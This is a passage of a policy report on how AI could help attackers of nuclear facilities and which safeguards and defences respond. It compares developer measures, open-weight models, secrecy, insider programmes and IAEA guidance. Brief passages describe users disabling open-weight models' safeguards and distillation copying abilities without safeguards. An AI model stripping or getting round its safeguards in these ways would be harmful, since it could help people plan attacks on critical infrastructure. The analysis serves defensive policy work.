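OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework set formal thresholds in three areas and placed nuclear and radiological capabilities in a separate category for further research. Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework grouped chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats together.

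Developers' rules cover attacks on nuclear facilities mainly under cybersecurity. The September system card lists the compromise of critical public infrastructure as an example of what Fable 5.1's safeguards are meant to prevent, and OpenAI's Critical level concerns attacks on well-protected critical systems. Both descriptions would cover a cyberattack on a nuclear plant, but not someone comparing plants using public sources or planning to get a person through the gate. The Frontier Model Forum's AI-nuclear programme gives the clearest statement that AI might be misused to help attackers target nuclear sites, but the Forum doesn't set its members' thresholds.

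Even tests with a nuclear part can leave out nuclear facilities. The nuclear scenario in the experiment by Amazon researchers and outside specialists was about smuggling.

### What each measure could do

Developers have five main kinds of measure, and they act at different points:

| Measure | What it acts on | Where it could help most |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal by the model | A request | Attack planning |
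| Classifiers | A conversation | Attack planning, and cyberattacks in progress |
| Filtering of training data | What the model learns | Planning that needs specialised knowledge |
| Account monitoring | A user's activity over time | Target selection and attack planning |
| Reports to police | The person using the account | Any time before execution |

None of them does much during a physical attack.

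Refusals and classifiers work best when the purpose of a request is clear. This happens more often in planning than in target selection, because a planner eventually has to move from asking how a facility works to asking how to defeat its protection. Lackner and Kara recommend that developers stop models from reconstructing non-public information about sensitive parts of a facility. This rule is better than blocking a whole subject because residents and journalists can still ask about what the operator has published, but it is hard to apply. A model that infers withheld information may have no way to recognize it as withheld, so developers would have to rely on general categories of sensitive detail.

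Training changes how likely a model is to refuse, and newer models aren't always stricter. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Outside experts can help find such gaps. Anthropic already has specialists in subjects such as terrorism test its policies against difficult prompts, and uses what they find in training and detection. People who protect nuclear sites could do the same testing.

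Strict blocking hinders legitimate users. Anthropic accepts that Fable 5.1's cyber classifiers will stop some harmless work, because it wanted a wider safety margin for a more capable model. To reduce the effect on legitimate users, it gives vetted people and organisations access to Mythos 5.1, which is the same model with looser safeguards. It also distinguishes between kinds of task. Opus 5 is allowed to look for flaws in source code, which defenders often need to do, but not in compiled programs, where attackers more commonly look. Target selection has no similar dividing line, since an attacker and a journalist might want the same comparison of the same plants. Blocking it would mostly affect people with good reasons to ask, including those who hold the industry to account.

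Filtering means removing material from the data before a model learns from it. The Frontier Model Forum considers this promising but says its effectiveness is an open research question. Filtering suits knowledge that is rare and dangerous in itself. The risk in target selection comes from combining ordinary information, so a developer would have to remove much of the ordinary record on nuclear power. That would make the model less useful to engineers and regulators, and a model with web search could retrieve much of the missing material anyway.

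Account monitoring is the measure best suited to requests that look innocent one at a time, because later questions may show whether someone who compared ten plants is a student writing an essay or an attacker focusing on one site and its guards. The system that cleared the false alarms about the Middle East did so by analysing several conversations together, and the same approach could in principle reveal a worrying pattern. But Anthropic describes using it on conversations that the classifier had already flagged. Looking for patterns among unflagged conversations would mean examining far more of what ordinary people write, which would intrude on their privacy and, because attackers are so rare, produce a great many false leads.

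Of the five measures, only a report to the police can stop the attacker as well as block the model's answer. Planning can take months, which gives investigators time that guards don't have once an attack begins. Anthropic has already passed information to government authorities in the naval targeting case. The usefulness of such reports depends on the evidence behind them, and police who receive thousands of reports about curious students will soon stop reading them carefully.

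Developers can also warn each other. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, Meserole (2026), who runs the Frontier Model Forum, told a US congressional committee that the Forum's six member companies share information about threats, including nuclear and radiological threats and cyberattacks, through a private channel. This matters because a company can ban an account but can't stop its owner from trying a competitor. Meserole wants such channels to favour useful signals over volume, and he asks for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law. The channel is voluntary, and developers outside the Forum aren't part of it.

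### Models that anyone can download

Most of these measures depend on the developer running the model. An open-weight model runs on the user's computers, so the developer has no account to monitor and nothing to report. Lackner and Kara add that a malicious user can easily disable an open-weight model's safeguards, and that some developers may never include adequate ones, whether from haste, ignorance or bad intent.

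Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. If that gap held for target selection, and a developer perfectly blocked this use of a new closed model, an attacker would have to wait about four months for an open model of similar ability. The delay would be useful because it would give facilities some time to prepare, but operators need much longer to change their physical protection.

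The average time by which open-weight models lag closed ones can understate how much less useful they are. In the Frenos tests, the best open-weight model was far less reliable than the strongest closed ones. That difference would matter most to a novice, at least until the open models catch up.

Distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one, helps them do so, though it also has many legitimate uses. Meserole warns that large-scale distillation without permission gives the new model the stronger one's abilities but not its safeguards, and that anyone can misuse the new model if its makers release it openly. His member companies also have a commercial reason to dislike distillation, because it lets competitors copy expensive work cheaply. The security argument doesn't depend on that motive, but it applies to any capable open-weight model, whether or not it was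 distilled.

Filtering training data is the measure most likely to keep working after release, because it doesn't depend on a safeguard that users can switch off. But it is the measure least suited to target selection, where the information is public and the model helps by processing all of it.

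## What the distinction means for the defence of facilities

Developers can block only some of the help that AI gives an attacker, so states and operators have to make the rest less useful. Which of them can do that depends on the phase. An operator can't stop anyone from comparing its site with others, but it can make a plan against the site more likely to fail. Once an attack has begun, the outcome depends on the barriers, alarms and guards already in place.

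### Target selection is a shared problem

An operator controls what it publishes about its own site, but not what regulators, suppliers and neighbours publish. It also can't tell whether its site is the weakest, because other operators keep their weaknesses secret. Lackner and Kara add that information about one facility can reveal something about another of the same design. A regulator's decision to publish may therefore affect a site in another country whose operator had no say in the decision.

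Besides controlling information, states can strengthen security at the least protected sites, which makes an attacker's ranking of sites less useful even when it is accurate. In the five-site example, improving the weakest site cut a fully informed group's chance of success from 13 to 4 per cent. Spending the same money on any other site would have left it at 13 per cent.

A national regulator can order such improvements. It needs to compare sites by how much harm a successful attack would do as well as by how well they are protected, or it might fortify a site where an attack would do little harm. Nobody has the authority to order improvements across borders. Probably nobody knows which of the world's sites are weakest either, and a list of them would be too dangerous to compile.

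The IAEA can send specialists to review how a country protects its nuclear facilities, and NTI counts more than 100 of these missions since 1996. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) reports that more and more countries requested reviews during the years of the Nuclear Security Summits, four meetings of world leaders between 2010 and 2016. But a government that neglects security may also be slow to ask for a review.

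States can also remove a target for theft by eliminating the weapons-usable material it holds. According to NTI, more than 20 countries have pledged not to use highly enriched uranium in new civilian facilities, and to convert or shut down existing reactors that use it as soon as feasible. Two of them, Nigeria and Poland, have since eliminated their stocks. A thief seeking weapons-usable material has no reason to choose a site that has none, however good the thief's AI model is. Removing the material does not prevent the sabotage of power plants, though.

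Political interest in such work has declined. In *Sustaining Attention on the Security of Nuclear Materials*, Holgate (2025), a former US ambassador to the IAEA, describes nuclear security as "in a phase of regression" since the summits. She thinks this is partly because states succeeded in permanently reducing many of the risks. NTI expects that dozens of countries may be considering nuclear energy for the first time, and some of them may lack experienced regulators. If they build plants before their regulators are ready, the weakest sites could fall further below the average while AI makes them easier to find.

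### When familiar protection is enough

The prediction that AI is unlikely to create new modes of attack is useful mainly because it implies that operators can meet better versions of familiar attacks by adding to the defences they already have. A fence delays an attacker for just as long whether a person or a model chose the target. A new mode of attack might require a kind of protection that no facility has, and operators could need years to design, license and build it. Protection against the attack itself therefore still depends on detection, delay and response, although faster cyberattacks leave operators less time to repair flaws in their software.

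A facility's safety margin depends on what the operator assumed about the attacker. Suppose responders need 10 minutes to arrive after the first alarm. An attacker needs 8 minutes to get through the barriers, and one who doesn't know the site loses another 4 finding the way. The attack takes 12 minutes, so the responders arrive with 2 minutes to spare.

An attacker who already knows the way needs only 8 minutes and finishes before responders arrive. The mode of attack is the same, and every barrier holds for as long as its designers intended, but the operator had counted the time an attacker would lose finding the way as part of the site's delay. Adding three minutes of delay that doesn't depend on the attacker's ignorance, or responding three minutes faster, would make the site safe again against this attacker.

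An operator can check for this mistake by recalculating its margins for an attacker who knows the site well, without having to settle how much the newest AI models add. If the margins hold, better information helps an attacker little, and if they don't, the site was already at risk from former employees.

NTI proposes something similar for the design basis threat. It wants IAEA guidance to call for nuclear power plants and Category I material to have protection against at least a baseline threat, which includes:

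- a well-placed insider;
- a modest group of well-trained and well-armed outsiders, operating as more than one team;
- insiders and outsiders working together;
- evolving threats such as cyberattacks and drones;
- plausible tactics that nobody has yet demonstrated.

A group with a well-placed insider knows more about the site than a model is likely to infer from public sources. A facility that can defeat such a group is therefore prepared for attackers who have most of the information that AI could add.

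A facility would still be less safe if AI made attacks more common. A design basis threat does not specify how often attacks will occur. If a site defeats 98 per cent of attacks, tripling the number of attempts roughly triples the risk that one succeeds. Police and intelligence services are responsible for stopping attackers before they reach the site.

Outsiders can't check which assumptions a country has made about attackers. The Cabinet Office's *Conventional attack*, an entry in an older edition of Britain's risk register, says that the country's nuclear regulator requires power sites to show that they can defeat "very advanced attacks". This suggests that British sites don't rely on attackers being ignorant, but "advanced" could refer to weapons and training rather than knowledge. Michael Shanks, an energy minister, told Parliament in April 2026 that the country regularly reviews its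 nuclear safety regime to respond to emerging threats (Shanks, 2026, *Nuclear Power Stations*). That assurance is too general to show whether anybody has changed an assumption because of AI.

NTI also wants states to analyse threats continuously, tell operators promptly what they find and monitor how the operators respond. It suggests that the design basis threat should cover tactics that attackers have used in the country or nearby regions. That rule is sensible for armed groups, which mostly operate where they have people, but it suits AI-assisted cyberattacks less well because an attacker can copy software from another continent in minutes.

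### Staff who trust their employer

The operator can do more than anyone else to counter recruitment and deception. NTI finds the current IAEA recommendations on insiders too limited and proposes that states set up insider threat programmes, nationally or at each facility, with regular reviews. More than 30 countries have already endorsed a joint commitment to establish such programmes.

These programmes depend on what staff are willing to tell their managers. A plant where people readily report a recruiter's approach is harder to infiltrate, however persuasive the recruiter's messages are. Surveillance may discourage such reports if staff come to see the security department as an opponent.

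NTI illustrates how trust can fail with the case of a guard at the Nevada National Security Site, a US government facility, who in 2017 reported sexual harassment, a sexual assault during training and reprisals for speaking out. NTI argues that guards cannot trust one another enough to defeat a dangerous attacker when some of them are attacking their teammates. Employees who have seen a colleague suffer for complaining are also less likely to report a strange message from a supposed recruiter. Protecting people who complain therefore improves security, for much less money than a fence.

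### What secrecy can still achieve

States have a legal basis for withholding sensitive information. The IAEA's draft guidance on information security (2025) cites the amended physical protection convention and the UN convention against nuclear terrorism. Withholding achieves less once information is public, because copies survive in archives and on private computers, and models that people have already downloaded may have learned from them. Taking a document offline then mostly inconveniences honest readers, who are less likely than attackers to have kept a copy.

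Withdrawing information can still help slowly, because what was already published goes out of date. If a tenth of what matters about a site changes each year, a little under half of an old description is still correct after seven years. An operator can speed this up by changing whatever is easy to change, such as routines. Walls and buildings last for decades, so secrecy that begins now does little to hide them.

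Secrecy is more useful for facilities that haven't been built yet, because less about them is already public. This applies especially to small modular reactors. If companies build many reactors to one design, how carefully they handle information about one reactor affects all the others.

Because pieces of public information can be combined, a single office needs to review everything published about a site together. It also needs a reason for each restriction. RAND's 2004 study found that few of the datasets US agencies had taken offline were both useful to an attacker and hard to replace, so most of those restrictions kept information from the public with little gain in security.

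Secrecy also makes facilities less safe. The worst releases from nuclear power plants so far came from accidents. In *Recommendations for the ongoing revision of IAEA NSS No 13*, Case Lackner, who also co-wrote the VCDNP report, attributes the accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan partly to failures in safety culture. Independent engineers, journalists and residents can sometimes notice a problem that an operator has overlooked or would prefer to ignore, but only if they can see the relevant records.

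Suppose, with invented figures, that a serious accident at a plant is ten times as likely as a successful attack, and that both would do the same harm. If secrecy cut the chance of a successful attack by 20 per cent but weakened oversight enough to raise the chance of an accident by 2 per cent, the two effects would cancel out. Secrecy would be worthwhile only if it hindered attackers a great deal or barely weakened oversight.

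Removing documents can also weaken public trust. A community that learns its regulator has done so may reasonably wonder whether the reason was terrorism or embarrassment. Lackner and Kara suggest that states may need to discuss how to balance security against releasing information to the public, but they don't recommend a general reduction in openness.

One way to strike that balance is to publish inspection results but restrict the technical detail that would help someone exploit a problem. Residents need to know whether an inspector found a serious problem, how much harm it could have done and whether the operator fixed it, but they seldom need that detail. Independent reviewers with security clearance can check it on the public's behalf, although the public then has to trust the reviewers.

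### The British risk register as a compromise

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published on 14 July, is the public version of a confidential government assessment. It is for businesses, voluntary groups and others who prepare for emergencies. The government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describes the approach as "transparent by default" but states that the register omits some highly sensitive areas. Pashby quotes the security minister, Angela Eagle, who argues that openness lets people scrutinise the government's assessments and challenge it to do things differently.

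Until 2025, for example, the register had separate entries for conventional attacks and cyberattacks on civil nuclear sites. According to Pashby, the 2026 edition covers both in a single entry, "malicious attack: civil nuclear", among the threats from states. Combining them makes sense because a cyberattack can support a physical one, and two teams that plan separately may each assume the other has covered the overlap.

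The entry also warns that AI can automate cyberattacks, making them faster and easier for less skilled people to launch. But the government's guide uses almost the same sentence about cyberattacks in general. The warning is therefore poor evidence that officials have found an AI threat specific to nuclear plants, though the confidential assessment may contain more.

EDF, which operates British nuclear plants, pointed out to Pashby that the register's scenario is a disruption, not a safety risk. In that scenario, normal operations stop until investigators have shown that the critical systems are unaffected. EDF has an interest in saying so, but it quotes the register in support. Readers of the register learn what kind of consequence the government is planning for but nothing about how an attacker might cause it, which is roughly the right balance between openness and secrecy.

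### Do attackers still give themselves away?

People planning an attack have traditionally had to ask questions and look around. They might visit a site more than once, phone with odd questions or request documents, and an alert employee might tell the police. If they can get the same information privately from a model, some of these warning signs disappear.

Suppose an attacker needs to make five visits or enquiries, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of making somebody suspicious. The chance that at least one does so is about 41 per cent. If AI reduces the five to one, the chance falls to 10 per cent.

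Nobody appears to have published a measurement of this effect, and there are reasons to think it is smaller than it seems. Search engines had replaced many enquiries before language models existed. Attackers also have reason to check a model's conclusions in person, since a mistake about the site could get them killed. And most people who ask odd questions about a nuclear plant are harmless, so the police may be losing many false leads along with a few good ones.

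Other warning signs remain when a group uses AI. The group still has to recruit people and acquire equipment, and any employee it contacts may report it. But these signs tend to appear later than the group's first questions, so the police have less time to act.

The early questions may leave a record with an AI company instead, possibly in another country. The company's staff may not know what matters to a nuclear regulator, and the police near the plant don't see the record. To connect the two, a regulator could at least tell developers whom to contact. An attacker who uses an open-weight model leaves no such record, which is one reason to keep training site staff to notice and report approaches.

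### Who should carry the burden

Lackner and Kara conclude that responsibility for managing the risk will fall "disproportionately" on the nuclear security community. They argue that facilities are too varied and secretive, and uses of AI too diverse, for developers to design safeguards that prevent every kind of misuse. Someone also has to keep assessing what each advance in AI means for specific facilities. Open-weight models make it unwise to rely on safeguards at all.

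The argument is sound as a forecast of who will have to act, but it doesn't settle who ought to pay. A developer that profits from a model could fund the analysis that its release makes necessary, even if only a regulator has the secrets needed to carry it out. Developers can also warn the whole sector before a more capable model comes out, which no operator can do.

Lackner and Kara recommend sharing such warnings at regular informal meetings where participants can speak without attribution, perhaps hosted by a civil society organisation. These meetings are quick to arrange and make it easier to be candid. But nobody there has the power to demand an answer, and developers who don't care about the problem can stay away.

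Lackner and Kara offer national authorities and operators five elements as a starting point. The table adds the phases that each element would affect most.

| Element | What it involves | Phases it affects most |
|---|---|---|
| Data security and management | Handling data with AI's ability to process it in mind | Target selection and attack planning |
| A systems approach | Analysing physical protection and computer security together, including failures that several systems share | Attack planning and execution |
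| Stronger cybersecurity | Preparing for attackers whose AI writes code and pursues goals with increasing independence | Execution |
| Supply chain security | Checking physical and digital suppliers, including impostors who pose as trusted ones | Attack planning and execution |
| Defence against social engineering | Detecting deceptive emails and teaching staff about recruitment by chatbot | Attack planning |

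Of the five elements, only data security deals directly with target selection, and none is about improving the weakest sites. This probably reflects the report's audience, since operators and regulators can train staff and check suppliers but can't raise standards in other countries. An operator could therefore adopt all five and leave the gap between the best and worst protected sites as wide as before.

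Lackner and Kara warn against a "static, checklist approach" because AI changes too quickly. They are right about the pace, but checklists are useful because an inspector can tell whether an operator has completed one, and would struggle to prove that an operator isn't adaptable. A regulator could instead set how often operators must review their assumptions, without specifying what the reviews should contain.

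### International guidance moves slowly

The current version of the IAEA's main recommendations on physical protection (INFCIRC/225) is the fifth revision, from 2011. According to Case Lackner's paper, it mentions cyberattacks in only two places. The agency began reviewing whether to update the text in 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT made language models widely familiar. In its project document for the update, the IAEA (2024) reports that the review found a need for only "a limited revision", mainly to clarify terms and remove inconsistencies.

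Member states approved the project at the end of 2024. The World Nuclear Transport Institute (WNTI), an industry body, summarised a meeting of the IAEA's guidance committee in its *Chair's report* (2025). The report put the draft at step 5 of the agency's procedure and listed further expert meetings for August and October 2025. The committee tentatively planned to meet again in June and November 2026. The March/April 2026 issue of The Foreign Service Journal described the update as still in progress, and the IAEA does not appear to have published a final text since. In *Strengthening IAEA Nuclear Security Guidance at a Pivotal Moment*, NTI expects its work on the review to continue "in the coming years".

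A new text will not change practice immediately. Case Lackner explains that the recommendations aren't binding and that many regulators follow their spirit rather than every word. Some international agreements adopt each revision automatically, while others refer to a particular revision. All member states must also agree to the changes, and she expects the delay to be longer the more ambitious they are.

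She therefore favours a few important changes and broad language about emerging threats, since the text has to last at least ten years. NTI builds on her paper but goes further by proposing a baseline threat and insider programmes. The two positions are compatible because NTI would put the baseline in the IAEA's more detailed guides, which can be updated faster. Those guides are also the better place for most advice about AI, which changes quickly. The committee has already approved a revision of one of them, on computer security for plant control systems, to cover AI and cloud computing.

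NTI wants the recommendations to call for national rules on the security of computers, networks and data connected with physical protection. Protection would extend to any digital system with access to sensitive data about a facility, including business systems and data stored remotely. Protecting these systems matters more now that a model can combine data from an office computer with public information. Both NTI and Case Lackner would address computer security throughout the text rather than in a separate chapter, which might make it look optional.

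Each state sets its own design basis threat, so it could adopt NTI's baseline, or a stricter one, before the IAEA finishes its revision.

### AI on the defenders' side

Operators can use AI too, and they have an advantage over attackers because they can give it their site's complete records. The fullest published discussion of priorities is in *Artificial Intelligence for (AI) Nuclear Security* (Baweja, Jain and Evans, 2025), a white paper by researchers at three US national laboratories. They wrote it for the part of the NNSA that helps other countries with nuclear security, after fifteen experts had answered a questionnaire, some alone and some in groups.

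The experts gave priority to monitoring for intruders, cybersecurity and detecting insiders. Most of this would help during an attack or shortly before one, whereas the specialists at the VCDNP's meetings expected AI to help attackers mainly in the earlier phases. Defenders' use of AI therefore doesn't directly counter attackers' use of it. Better cameras, for example, can make a well-informed attacker's plan fail, even though they won't make it harder to compare sites from a distance.

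Some experts thought language models could summarise long documents or write realistic scenarios for training exercises, including attacks that guards might not anticipate. One saw "no clear use case for LLMs at this point", and several worried that false information from the models could have serious consequences. The white paper records opinions from August 2025 and doesn't measure how well any system works. Models have improved since then, but a security manager still needs evidence from tests in realistic conditions.

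Insider detection is the hardest of the three priorities. Suppose a plant has 1,000 employees, one of whom is planning sabotage, and a system that catches 80 per cent of insiders and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else. The system would flag about 50 innocent people and have a 20 per cent chance of missing the insider. If managers treated everyone flagged as a suspect, staff might become less willing to report what they notice. It is safer for a supervisor to talk to flagged employees than to suspend them because of the flag.

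An operator or regulator could also have a model examine everything public about a site to see whether the model reaches a conclusion that should be secret. This would address target selection directly, because it tests all the public information together. Unlike an attacker, the operator would know whether the conclusion was right. The operator would have to run the model on its own isolated computers and protect the results as carefully as any other secret, because a correct answer would describe the site's weakness.

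Baweja and colleagues report that the experts wanted to start with small trials and judge them by measures such as faster responses, lower costs and fewer staff hours spent on routine monitoring. The staff-hours measure needs care because an operator could use the savings to employ fewer guards. It may then detect an intruder sooner but have fewer people to send. Security improves if the operator uses the saved hours for training or patrols instead.
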